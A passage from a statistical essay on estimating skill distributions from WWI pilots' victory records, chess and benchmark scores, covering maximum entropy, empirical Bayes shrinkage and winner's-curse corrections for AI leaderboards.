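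The larger disagreement concerns the very best pilots. However we set a and b, a beta distribution includes some pilots whose defeat rate is close to zero. As the others drop out, these pilots make up a growing share of the survivors, so the predicted rate keeps falling toward zero. By fight 50 it is about 0.8%, or 1.0% with the higher rate for the fifth fight. With the two groups, nobody has a defeat rate below 3%, so the predicted rate stops falling there. The recorded rates leveled off near 3%, which suggests that few if any of the pilots were close to invincible. But very few pilots reached a fiftieth fight, and no one can check the curves directly there.

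Such extrapolation can be unreliable, as forecasts of subscription renewals show. Fader and Hardie fitted the beta model to seven years of renewals for two groups of customers, and their forecasts of how many would remain after twelve years were only 2% and 4% too high. When Fader and colleagues refitted the model to just four years of renewals, the forecast remained good for one group but was poor for the other, whose settings changed greatly, from a = 0.67 and b = 3.8 to a = 1.28 and b = 7.8. The model fitted the early years well for both groups, so a good early fit did not guarantee a good forecast.

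The two-group distribution fits the recorded pilot rates better than the beta, but this doesn't show that there were exactly two kinds of pilot, because many other distributions would fit about as well. Likelihood alone isn't enough to choose among them, so Simkin and Roychowdhury used maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits.

### The same model for benchmark scores

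An AI model doesn't leave a benchmark after its first failure. It attempts all n tasks, and the leaderboard reports how many it solved. If a model with a true score s takes n independent tasks, the number solved follows a binomial distribution. For a model picked at random from the field, we again average over the skill distribution, written g(s) here:

Pr(w of n solved) = C(n, w) ∫ s^w (1 − s)^(n−w) g(s) ds

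C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose which w of the n tasks the model solves. If the models' errors are independent, the likelihood of a leaderboard is the product of the models' individual likelihoods.

Benchmark scores avoid two problems with the pilots' victory counts. Every model gets the same number of tasks, so no record is cut short, as a pilot's could be by the end of a war. A model with fixed weights that attempts each task separately also doesn't learn from one task to the next.

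The formula leads back to the subtraction used earlier to remove noise from the spread of scores. If s̄ is the average true score in the field, the variance of the observed scores is

Var(w/n) = s̄(1 − s̄)/n + (1 − 1/n) × Var(s)

The first term is the noise, and the second is almost exactly the variance of true skill. The full formula also gives the shape of the distribution, including how far its upper end extends.

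The simple product is correct even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as each model gets its own random selection, because s already averages over easy and hard tasks. On a shared benchmark, differences in difficulty make the models' errors correlated, so the simple product is no longer correct.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, handles this by modeling each answer instead of the total. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, a 2025 paper, applies it to language models. In the *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) version, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a given task is

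1 / (1 + exp(−c(θ − d)))

where d is the task's difficulty and c describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a related formula that allows for lucky guesses, and applies it to total scores on the simplifying assumption that all questions in a subtask are equally hard. Without such an assumption, the method needs the result of every task, which many leaderboards don't publish.

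### Estimating the distribution without assuming a shape

Statisticians have worked for decades on estimating a distribution like g(s) without assuming its shape. Frederic Lord studied the problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where many people each answer a few questions. A general method is to search all possible distributions for the one that makes the observed data most probable. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) traces this method to a 1956 paper by Kiefer and Wolfowitz.

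We can estimate the spread of skill in a large population even when we know very little about each member. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of many coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, then almost all the coins must be fair. If their biases varied, more of them would land the same way twice. Even a coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair.

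Tian and colleagues applied the idea to about 8,000 litters of dogs to find out whether some litters have a built-in tendency toward males or females. Using the litters with at least ten puppies, they couldn't distinguish the result from every puppy having a 50% chance of being male, whereas a similar test had rejected equal skill for the pilots. In another test, they used ten or fewer records per flight to estimate how the chance of a late departure varied across 25,156 airline flights. The estimate closely matched the distribution calculated from the full data, which had at least 50 records per flight.

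Short records limit what we can learn about the spread of skill, because with n trials per individual the data depend only on the first n moments of the skill distribution (the averages of s, s², and so on up to sⁿ). Suppose a huge number of models each attempt two tasks, and a third of them solve both, a third solve one and a third solve neither. Their true scores could be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, or half could be 21% and half 79%. Both distributions would produce the same results on two tasks, and even on three. The pilots' P(n) is also a moment, the average of (1 − r)^n, and it becomes very imprecise for large n because so few pilots fought that often.

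Vinayak, Kong and colleagues worked out how accurate the shape-free method is for binomial data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019). They measured error by how far the estimated skills would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. When the population is very large and each member has only a few trials, quadrupling the trials per member cuts the maximum possible error to about a quarter. If we treat the raw success rates as the true skills, the same increase only halves the error. No method can improve on the shape-free method by more than a constant factor.

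Leaderboards usually have the opposite problem, with hundreds of tasks and only tens of models. Each model's score is fairly precise, but there are too few models to show the shape of the distribution, especially at the top. Adding more tasks would not help much to show that shape.

Chae, Martin and Walker (2017) point out in *Fast nonparametric near-maximum likelihood estimation of a mixing density* that the shape-free estimate also puts all the probability on separate points, as the two-group distribution does, even when skill varies smoothly. Spikes in an unsmoothed estimate are therefore not evidence that the field consists of distinct classes. Chae and colleagues study an algorithm that starts from a smooth curve and improves it step by step, and they propose a rule for stopping it while the curve is still smooth.

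Sometimes, though, there are separate groups. *Approximate nonparametric maximum likelihood inference for mixture models via convex optimization* (2016) applies a method that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of skill to baseball batting. For all players together, the method's estimates had the lowest error of the methods compared, less than a third of the error of the players' raw averages. The estimated distribution had two humps, which makes sense for a dataset that mixes pitchers, who are mostly poor hitters, with everyone else. A beta distribution can't have two humps between its ends, so it would have hidden the difference between the groups.

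The newest work applies the same mathematics to the problems inside a benchmark. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) studies how a language model's success probability varies between problems when it attempts each one n times. A moderate number of attempts gives a close estimate of the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time. It gives only a useful lower bound on the share the model could ever solve, because the model may still have a small chance of solving a problem that it failed every time. The undefeated pilots pose the same difficulty. A pilot with 20 victories and no defeats might be invincible, but a pilot with a defeat rate of 14% would have a 5% chance of the same record.

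Ye also tested a common shortcut, which treats the raw success rates as the true ones and resamples them to get an error bar. In 41 of 135 simulated settings, the resulting intervals missed the true value too often.

For a leaderboard, the shape of the distribution of true scores matters most when we judge the leader. In the earlier example, twenty models averaged 70%, each on its own 500 tasks, with a true spread of 1.4 points. Their true scores could follow a bell curve, or nineteen models could have a true score of 69.7% and one 76.2%, which gives the same average and spread. If the top model scored 76%, our best estimate of its true score would be about 72% under the bell curve and about 75% with the single outlier.

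## Choosing a skill distribution by maximum entropy and placing the record-holder in it

The skill distribution that makes the German pilots' records most probable is too jagged to be believable. To find it, Simkin and Roychowdhury divided the possible defeat rates into 100 cells, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and the total probability into 1,000 units of 0.001. They scattered the units among the cells at random. A computer then took one unit from the first cell, tried it in all 100, and left it where the likelihood was highest. It did the same for each cell in turn, starting over after the last, until no move raised the likelihood.

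From 500 random starts, the search ended in 33 different distributions, all irregular and similar to each other. The best of them was only 1.002 times as likely as the worst.

### Why the best fit comes out in spikes

The 33 end points are probably an artifact of the search. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, explain that fitting a distribution in this way is a convex problem, so the likelihood has only one peak. But a search that moves one unit at a time can stop just short of that peak, at a point where only two simultaneous moves would raise the likelihood.

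The shape is irregular because maximum likelihood tends to put all the probability on separate points. Koenker and Gu simulated 1,000 observations from a smooth population and fitted them on a grid of 1,000 possible values. Only 13 of those values received more than 0.001 of the probability. In a real experiment, two people each flicked 16 thumbtacks nine times on each of ten surfaces and recorded how often the tacks landed point up. The best fit to these results put all the probability on three points.

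*Deconvolution, convex optimization, non-parametric empirical Bayes and treatment of non-response* (Greenshtein and Itskov, 2014) uses data of the same form as the pilots' records, such as the number of visits an interviewer makes before a household responds. Greenshtein and Itskov point out that if a record can take only J different values, at least one best-fitting distribution has at most J − 1 points, though others may fit equally well.

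Three points are enough for the pilots too. Suppose 12% of pilots lose 90% of their fights, 33% lose 36%, and 55% lose 3%. The table compares this distribution with one in which the defeat rates of the worst 12% are spread evenly from 80% to 100%, those of the middle 33% from 7% to 65%, and those of the best 55% from 0% to 7%. The predictions from both distributions use the recorded number of pilots in each fight.

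| Fight | Recorded defeats | Three points | Spread-out version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 434 | 428 | 433 |
| 2 | 138 | 135 | 126 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | 61 |
| 4 and 5 | 60 | 67 | 62 |
| 6 to 10 | 51 | 55 | 58 |
| 11 to 30 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| After 30 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

The record is about seven times as likely under the three points as under the spread-out version, which is weak evidence for choosing between such different pictures of the pilots. The simpler distributions considered earlier do much worse. The two groups matched the first, fifth and later fights, but they would have lost 19% of second fights, whereas the real pilots lost 13.9%. The whole record is about a hundred times as likely under the beta curve as under the two groups, and more than a hundred thousand times as likely under the three points as under the beta curve.

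### Adding entropy to the fit

To choose among distributions that fit about equally well, Simkin and Roychowdhury used the information entropy

s = −∫ p(r) ln p(r) dr

which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. On the grid of 100 cells, the corresponding formula is s = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the probability in cell k. It gives zero when all the probability is in one cell and ln 100, or 4.6, when every cell has the same amount.

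They assumed that a distribution's plausibility before seeing the records was proportional to e^s. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood f gives e^s × f, which is largest when ln(f) + s is largest. They searched for the distribution that maximizes this sum in the same way as before, and this time all 100 runs ended at the same maximum.

The mathematics shows why entropy smooths the curve. If we give the entropy a weight λ and maximize ln(f) + λs, the solution has the form

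p(r) = C × exp(G(r) / λ), with G(r) = Σ L_i(r) / L̄_i

Here L_i(r) is the likelihood of pilot i's record at defeat rate r, L̄_i is its average over the whole distribution, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. G(r) is a sum of smooth curves, one for each pilot, so p(r) is also smooth, and it is never exactly zero. When λ is very small, dividing by it turns small differences in G into very large differences in p, and p(r) becomes a set of narrow spikes.

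### How much the entropy decides

Because s runs only from 0 to 4.6, the prior e^s can favor one distribution over another by a factor of at most 100. The evidence against equal skill is far stronger, since the data are more than 10^110 times as likely under the three-point distribution as under a single shared defeat rate. The entropy therefore affects the choice only between distributions with similar likelihoods.

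There the prior can decide between the two. The three points have an entropy of 0.95 if each fills one cell, and the spread-out version has an entropy of 3.72, so the prior favors the spread-out version by a factor of e^2.77, or about 16. The likelihood favors the three points by a factor of seven, which leaves the spread-out version a little more than twice as probable.

The result depends on the weight given to entropy, and the paper is inconsistent about it. Its main text adds s to ln(f), but its appendix, which describes the actual search, adds ln(s). (The appendix must use the sum over cells, because the integral is never positive and so has no logarithm.) Adding ln(s) multiplies the likelihood by s instead of e^s. This favors the spread-out version by a factor of only 3.72/0.95, or about four, and the three-point version scores higher. Near an entropy of 3.7, adding ln(s) has about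 the same effect as adding s with a weight of 0.27.

Physicists who use maximum entropy to reconstruct spectra and images from noisy measurements have long argued about this weight. *Algorithms for optimized maximum entropy and diagnostic tools for analytic continuation* (2015) describes three ways to choose it. The "historic" method adjusts the weight until the curve misses the data by as much as noise typically would. It works well only with a lot of data and accurately known noise. The "classic" method treats the weight as another unknown and takes its most probable value. Bryan's method averages the solutions over all weights.

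In the examples in *ana_cont* (2021), a software package for such problems, both the classic method and Bryan's method could produce extra peaks with no physical meaning. The package can instead use the weight at which the misfit begins to rise sharply. *10 GHz Tenerife CMB observations at 8 degree resolution and their analysis*, which maps faint radiation from the sky, calls the best choice of weight "somewhat controversial" and says the weight's absolute value is meaningless because it depends on how the problem is scaled. A weight of exactly 1 for the pilots therefore has no special justification.

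The choice of cells is another hidden assumption. With no data, maximum entropy would spread pilots evenly across the cells, so if each cell covers one percentage point of fights lost, as many pilots would lose between 1% and 2% of their fights as between 51% and 52%. But a pilot who loses 1% of fights wins an average of 99 before the first defeat, while one who loses 2% wins 49. Cells of equal width in expected victories would give a different maximum-entropy distribution, especially among the best pilots.

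### Other ways to smooth

Entropy is one of several penalties on rough curves. *Connecting Tikhonov regularization to the maximum entropy method for the analytic continuation* (2022) shows that Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes squared departures from a default curve, approximates the entropy penalty.

Statisticians who estimate skill distributions mostly use methods other than maximum entropy. Koenker and Gu describe Bradley Efron's method, which builds the logarithm of the curve from a few smooth pieces and penalizes large coefficients. A simpler option is to blur the spikes of the maximum likelihood solution. The analyst has to choose the number of pieces or the amount of blur, just as Simkin and Roychowdhury had to choose the weight. Chae and colleagues instead proposed early stopping, which uses the data to determine when the curve is detailed enough.

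Kim and Sen (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, estimate the amount of blur from the data. They assume that each true skill is a hidden value plus bell-shaped variation, and look for the largest variation compatible with the observations. If skill is distributed this way, the estimated curve approaches the truth much faster than the spikes do. If not, the curve still approaches the truth under some further conditions, but very slowly. They call the assumption a "bet on smoothness", a phrase they take from earlier work.

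In Koenker and Gu's simulation, the 13 spikes represented the smooth population very poorly, but they gave excellent estimates of each individual's expected value, except at the far upper end, where there were few observations. The argument over smoothing therefore matters little for predicting how many fights a typical ten-victory pilot will win next, but it does matter for estimating what share of pilots were better than Richthofen.

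### The posterior for Richthofen

With p(r) as the prior, the distribution of defeat rates for a pilot who won 80 fights and lost the next is

p(r | 80 victories, then a defeat) = r (1 − r)^80 p(r) / ∫ r′ (1 − r′)^80 p(r′) dr′

For an undefeated pilot, the single factor r cancels from the numerator and denominator. If p(r) is right, the formula needs no further correction for our having picked Richthofen because of his record.

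The likelihood r(1 − r)^80 peaks at a defeat rate of 1/81, or 1.2%. Simkin and Roychowdhury's posterior peaks at 2.5%, because their maximum-entropy curve has many more pilots near 2.5% than near 1.2%, and the likelihood at 2.5% is still 72% of its maximum. On that curve, about 27% of pilots had a defeat rate of 2.5% or lower, so Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that Richthofen was probably only in the top 27%. A pilot with a 2.5% defeat rate would win 80 fights in a row 13% of the time.

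Ernst Udet's record of 62 victories without a defeat is 3.5 times as likely at a defeat rate of 1% as at 3%. Richthofen's longer record, which ended in a defeat, is only 1.7 times as likely at 1% as at 3%.

The 27% applies only to the 1,761 pilots who had at least one victory or defeat. The other 1,133 had neither, so they don't affect the estimated distribution, and we can extend it to them only by assuming that they were similar.

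### What a most likely value leaves out

The peak of a posterior doesn't show how wide or lopsided the distribution is. Under the spread-out version, Richthofen's most likely defeat rate is 1.2%, but the posterior mean is 2.3%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 5.9%. That interval corresponds to ranks from the top 2% of pilots to the top 46%.

This interval assumes we know the skill distribution, but we don't. Moving the best group in the three-point distribution from 3% to 2.5%, with small adjustments to the others, makes the records only four times less likely. The table shows what each distribution implies for Richthofen.

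| Skill distribution | Likelihood relative to the first row | Richthofen's most likely defeat rate | Share of pilots as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, best 55% at 3% | 1 | 3% | 55% |
| Three points, best 53% at 2.5% | 1/4 | 2.5% | 53% |
| Spread-out version, best 55% from 0 to 7% | 1/7 | 1.2% | 10% |

These differences in likelihood are too small to rule out any of the three. In the first two cases, Richthofen had exactly the same skill as more than half the pilots. In the third, he was most likely in the top 10%. The 27% lies between these extremes, and its exact value comes largely from the smoothing. In all three cases, the records can be explained without assuming that Richthofen was one in a thousand.

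More data would help only slowly. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, proved that when scores have bell-shaped noise, the average of an individual's posterior is easy to estimate, but its percentiles are extremely hard to estimate because their error shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of individuals, n. If the error shrank in proportion to 1/ln(n), going from 1,761 pilots to 1.76 million would about halve it. In Xie's simulations, intervals built from such percentiles still came close to the intended coverage, even in small samples.

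A more cautious approach is to report a range that covers every distribution that fits the data. Greenshtein and Itskov compute such ranges by convex optimization. *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis* (Ignatiadis and Wager, 2019) constructs intervals that allow for the bias of an estimate that improves slowly as data are added. For Richthofen's rank, the range would have to include at least 10% to 55%.

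### Were aces born or made?

All these calculations assume that a pilot's defeat rate never changed, an assumption older than Simkin and Roychowdhury's paper. *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*, a US Air Force report (Millikam and Frick, 1970), reprinted H. Weiss's analysis of Richthofen's fighter wing, French squadrons of the First World War and a German wing of the Second. Weiss counted "decisive combats", in which a pilot either scored or died, and found that the loss rate fell steeply over the first five and leveled off at about 2% after ten.

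Weiss considered whether this was learning or "the survival of the fittest" and chose the second, because a twentyfold improvement in five fights seemed implausible. Weiss then calculated a skill distribution from the share of pilots who survived each number of fights. It was U-shaped, with many good pilots, many poor ones and few in between.

Weiss's argument is weaker for the German force as a whole. Its defeat rate fell by a factor of only 3.5 between the first fight and the fifth, which beginners might well achieve by learning. Millikam and Frick also objected that the U shape follows from the assumption of fixed skill and so can't be evidence for it. They thought both effects were probably present. Either explanation would also fit the Korean War, in which US pilots shot down six enemy aircraft for each loss in the summer of 1950 and 16 in July 1953.

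*The Ace Paradox* (MacKay, Strong and Wood, 2026) concludes that the aces of the Second World War were made rather than born. The German air force kept its aces fighting and sent poorly trained novices to join them, while the Allies regularly moved theirs into training roles. Allied aces had far fewer victories, but they improved the pilots who came after them.

Simkin and Roychowdhury rightly acknowledge that learning would make Richthofen's inborn ability less exceptional than they estimate. But if skill means the chance of winning the next fight, Richthofen could have learned enough from his 80 victories to become far better than most of the pilots around him.

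Effort also varied. In their study of public honors, Ager and colleagues found that a former comrade's mention in the armed forces' daily bulletin raised a pilot's monthly victories from 0.7 to 1.4 and the monthly death rate from 2.7% to more than 4.1%. Conditions changed even more. The air force lost 1.8% of its fighter pilots in January 1942 and 25% in May 1944, so the same pilot's prospects would have depended heavily on the year.

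### Opponents and disputed credits

German pilots of the First World War were credited with 8.3 victories for each defeat, and better flying is only one possible reason. Many of their opponents flew less well-armed aircraft. The Germans also fought mostly behind their own lines, so a German pilot who was shot down could often land in friendly territory, while an Allied pilot who was shot down there became a prisoner and counted as a German victory.

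Advantages that every German pilot shared don't affect comparisons among them, but a pilot who met easier opponents would look more skilled. Weiss found that high scores didn't come mainly from "sitting ducks". On average, fighters made up about half of a pilot's victims.

Credits were sometimes assigned unfairly. When two German pilots claimed the same aircraft, higher rank or a higher score could help decide who got the credit. Simkin and Roychowdhury mention several cases and note that this practice, if widespread, could create aces by itself, because each credit would make the next one easier to get. They found no evidence that it was widespread and ignored it. If 20 of Richthofen's 80 victories belonged to others, the peak of the likelihood would move only from 1.2% to 1.6%. The effect on the whole distribution could be larger, because each misassigned credit would also lower another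 pilot's score.

### The same kind of record in chess

In chess, a record can be compared with a separate measure of skill, the Elo rating, which is based on many games. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2015) used the Elo ratings of 371 international title holders to calculate each player's expected score against a random member of the group. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.85 and roughly followed a bell curve.

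They then calculated how many games each player would win before their first defeat, treating the expected score as the chance of winning. The resulting distribution looked much like the pilots' victory counts, with many short records and a few long ones. Victory counts can therefore be lopsided even when skill follows a bell curve.

Much of the luck comes from stopping at the first defeat. Bobby Fischer had the highest expected score, 0.85, and Mikhail Botvinnik had 0.80. If each played until his first loss, Fischer would have the longer winning streak 53% of the time and Botvinnik 38%, and they would tie the rest of the time. If each played 500 games instead, Fischer would have more wins about 98% of the time. A benchmark with a fixed number of tasks is like the 500-game contest, so a model's score is a much better measure of its skill than a pilot's victory count is of the pilot's skill.

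### Luck in the game and closeness in the field

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, distinguish two reasons why the better side may lose. If Δ is the difference in skill between two players, the better one wins with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

The luck parameter α is the share of games decided as if by a coin toss. The depth of competition β is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of players, where a one-level gap means the better player wins 73% of the time when α is zero.

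Estimated depths were 0.68 for Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.73 for international soccer. Groups of animals competing for dominance had far greater depths, up to about 100 for captive hyenas. Chess looks shallow here partly because depth also depends on who is playing, and its depth would be even lower in a tournament of grandmasters. Similarly, a close contest among the top AI models doesn't show that benchmark scores are determined by luck.

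The data often can't separate the two parameters. A player who wins 60% of games may be slightly better at a game of pure skill, or may win 70% of the half decided by skill and 50% of the half decided by a coin flip. For most sports and games, Jerdee and Newman couldn't rule out an α of zero.

The pilots' records have the same ambiguity. The defeat rate leveled off near 3%, which could mean that the best pilots were about equally good. It could also mean that even a perfect pilot had about a 3% chance of losing any fight, for example through engine failure, so any differences in skill among the best pilots would not show up in their records.

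Jerdee and Newman also tested the prior by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. Plain maximum likelihood did markedly worse than the same model with a prior. It can give an unbeaten player an infinite rating, just as it would give Udet a defeat rate of zero. The peak of a posterior can also mislead. For basketball, the average estimate of depth was 1.01, but the value at the joint peak of all the parameters was 10.79.

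### Pilots and frozen AI models

A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, fits the assumption of fixed skill much better than a pilot does, and evaluators can keep testing it after it fails. Millikam and Frick wanted to study pilots in simulators because the losers could fight again only there. Every model on a benchmark can face the same tasks, and no model gets credit for another's answer because of its rank, although a judge model can still be biased toward some models. The budget and software that a developer gives a model are the closest equivalent to a pilot's effort, and evaluators can hold them constant.

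The idea of a population fits AI models less well than it fits the pilots. The pilots were separate people, and nearly all of them are in the records. Leaderboard entries often share a base model, and developers decide which ones to submit. The field also keeps changing, so a distribution fitted to last year's models may be a poor prior for this year's. A model may have seen some of the questions in training, which would raise its score on the benchmark but not on fresh tasks.

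There are also far fewer models than pilots, so the entropy, which only broke ties for the pilots, would noticeably change how much of the winner's lead we attribute to skill. In the earlier example, the scores of twenty models on separate tests had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the standard error from noise was 2.05 points. If true skill follows a bell curve, the likelihood is highest when the standard deviation of skill is 1.3 points, but it is only about twice as high as when all the models are equally skilled. Adding the entropy with a weight of 1 raises the best estimate to 1.6 points, and the share of the variance attributed to skill rises from 29% to 39%.

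## Correcting a leaderboard on which every entrant is visible

Statisticians correct a leader's score for luck by moving it toward the average of the field, a method called shrinkage. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the variance in scores comes from skill. The method suits leaderboards where, as in the pilots' records, every result is public and the leader is just the entrant with the highest score.

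### Shrinking the leader's score

If true scores and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a model's true score is

estimate = field average + S × (observed score − field average)

where S is the share of the variance in observed scores that is skill. Subtracting the noise variance, as before, gives this share.

Suppose a field averages 75%, the leader scored 79%, and a third of the variance in scores comes from differences in skill. The estimate of the leader's true score keeps a third of its four-point lead, which gives 75 + 4/3, or about 76.3%. If each model took its own set of 500 tasks, the posterior standard deviation is 1.1 points. The leader's true score then has a 95% chance of lying between 74.1% and 78.5%, and less than a 1% chance of being as high as the published 79%.

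The winner's curse grows with the number of entrants, but the formula doesn't include that number because a larger field already tends to produce a higher winning score. In this field, the best of five models would score 77.8% on average, the best of twenty 79.4% and the best of a hundred 81.0%. Shrinkage removes two thirds of each winner's lead over the field's average, or 1.8, 3.0 and 4.0 points, which is how much the winners' scores exceed their true scores on average.

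Shrinkage leaves the order unchanged when all the scores are equally noisy, but it can change the winner when some are noisier than others. A model that scored 80% on only 100 tasks would keep about a tenth of its lead over the average, for an estimate of 75.5%, and would fall behind the model that scored 79% on 500 tasks.

With the 66% share from the earlier shared-task example, the leader would keep more of its lead, and the estimate would be 77.6%. Shrinkage corrects only that lead, so the estimate would still be too high if the whole set of tasks happened to be easy.

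### Does picking the winner call for a further correction?

Shrinkage treats every model alike and makes no special adjustment for the leader, even though we singled it out for its high score. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that no such adjustment is needed. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, quotes his explanation that posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data". Once we have used all the scores, knowing which is highest adds no information. Methods that don't use a prior do need a correction for selection, so Dawid called the contrast a paradox.

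Senn checked the claim with a simulation of 1,000 runs. Each run drew ten true values and added noise with four times their variance. Senn then picked one of the ten at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest observed value in the other half. In theory, the true value should average a fifth of the observed one. The slope of true values on observed values was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had much higher observed values, but for a given observed value, the true value averaged about the same in both groups.

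Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that using a fully specified bell curve as a prior assumes as much as if we had already seen the true values of thousands of treatments. The results of the nine other treatments in an experiment therefore add almost nothing to what we know about the winner.

On a real leaderboard, we don't know the skill distribution in advance, and the other scores strongly affect our estimate of the leader's skill. Senn's example is a class of similar drug compounds, but it applies equally to models that share a base model. Scores here are measured in standard deviations of true skill from the overall average, and the noise has half the variance of skill. The best of 100 related models scores 3, and the others average 1. If we ignore the relationship, the estimate for the best is 3/1.5 = 2. If the related models are all equally good, so that skill varies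 only between families, the estimate is about 1.0. If only a quarter of the variance in skill lies between families, it is 2.2. The scores are the same in all three cases, so whether we judge the leader to be outstanding or merely from a good family depends on what we assume about how skill varies between and within families.

An analyst can also go wrong by shrinking the winner's score without using the others. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives an example in which the true values of ten treatments share half their variance, and the noise variance is four times the total variance of the true values. Shrinking a winning score of 3.25 on its own gives 0.65, but taking into account that it was the highest of ten lowers the estimate to 0.40. When noise is more strongly correlated than skill, as it may be on a shared benchmark, shrinking the score on its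 own removes too much, because a model that beat the whole field on the same tasks can't owe its position to easy tasks. Using all the scores in the calculation removes both errors, as Dawid's argument implies.

A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem. A model that solves 395 of 500 tasks has a posterior mean of 78.9% under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), almost exactly its raw score of 79%. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines explains that such a prior amounts to a strong claim when we have selected the winner. It implies that true scores are so widely spread that luck could hardly have decided the ranking. Dawid wrote that selection can leave a Bayesian result's sensitivity to its prior "enormously inflated".

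García Rasines also presents a distinction by the statistician Daniel Yekutieli that shows when Dawid's argument applies. Suppose a university sees only the exam grades of the students it admitted. If it wants to know the ability of each admitted student, it can use the ordinary posterior, because better students really were more likely to get in. If it wants to know the average ability of everyone at a school, it must correct for the missing grades, because admission can't change that average. In the second case, the correct posterior is

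p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × L(θ) / φ(θ)

where L(θ) is the ordinary likelihood and φ(θ) is the chance that a result passes the selection when the true value is θ. Choosing the leader from a field of different models is like the first case. Rerunning one model until it gets a high score is like the second, because the model's true score stays the same however many times it runs.

Dawid's argument is correct, but it assumes the right skill distribution. With few models, that is often the least certain part of the calculation.

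### Estimating the correction from the slope of the scores

One way to apply shrinkage without first estimating the skill distribution is a formula that Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie. Bradley Efron examined its strengths and limits in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). For a score z with bell-shaped noise of variance σ², the posterior mean of the true score is

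E(true score | z) = z + σ² × d/dz ln f(z)

where f(z) is the distribution of the observed scores. The correction depends on how steeply this distribution rises or falls at z. In the example above, σ² is 3.75 and the slope of ln f at 79% is −0.71 per point, so the correction is −2.7 points and the estimate is again 76.3%.

The slope matters because it shows whether good or bad luck is more likely. A score of 79% could come from a model with a true score of 77% and two points of good luck, or from one with a true score of 81% and two points of bad luck. In the example's skill distribution, models at 77% are about 5,000 times as common as models at 81%, so good luck is the more likely explanation.

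The formula also shows that the correction depends on how true skill is distributed among the models. If skill follows a bell curve, the correction grows in proportion to how far ahead the leader is. If the number of models falls by a constant percentage for each extra point of true skill, the correction levels off, so a leader far ahead of the field loses no more points than one slightly ahead.

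García Rasines describes estimating f by sorting the scores into bins and fitting a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. In one of Efron's examples, the analyst wants to correct the top 100 of 5,000 estimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the same approach for genetic studies, which compare very many sites across the genome. But a leaderboard usually has only a handful of scores near the top, where the formula needs the slope.

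### Correcting the winner without a skill distribution

Other methods correct directly for the selection, without modeling the skill distribution. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for the top-ranked option and applies them to job-training programs chosen for their estimated effect on earnings.

The conditional method starts from the fact that the winner's score had to beat all the others. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes the distribution of that score as a truncated normal, a bell curve with part of it cut off. If the models took separate tests, the part below the runner-up's score is cut off. For each possible true score, we can calculate the chance that the winner would score at least as high as it did, given that it beat the runner-up. The estimate is the true score at which this chance is one half, so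 it is too high as often as it is too low.

Suppose again that the leader has 79% and the standard error is 1.94 points. If the runner-up has 74%, the estimate stays at 79.0%, because a leader that far ahead needed no luck to win. The estimate falls to 77.0% if the runner-up has 78%, and to about 66% if the runner-up has 78.8%, which is one task behind on a 500-task test. That last figure would be implausible if the rest of the field averaged 75%, but the method doesn't use the field average.

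Its confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that they can become infinitely long when the best options are close together, which is common at the top of an AI leaderboard. Andrews and colleagues therefore also developed a hybrid method that limits the conditional interval to the range of a more conservative one, wide enough to cover the true scores of all the possible winners at once. With twenty models on separate tests, the conservative interval for this leader would run from about 73% to 85%.

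*Infer-and-widen, or not?* explains that, because of the limit, the hybrid interval contains the true score with the stated probability on average over all the possible winners, but no longer for each particular winner.

A leaderboard shows every entry, including those near the bottom, which have usually been unlucky. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) applies similar corrections to league tables, lowering the scores at the top and raising those at the bottom.

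### Redrawing the tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's luck by rerunning the contest on a computer. Their method needs a table that shows how every entry did on every task, but it requires no skill distribution and no new model runs. For the 500 tasks and 173 entries in their February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once. Every entry is judged on the same draw.
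2. Rank all the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of this draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The difference is its excess.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excesses.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

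With N tasks in the benchmark and m in each draw, the formula is

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the m drawn tasks − its score on all N tasks)

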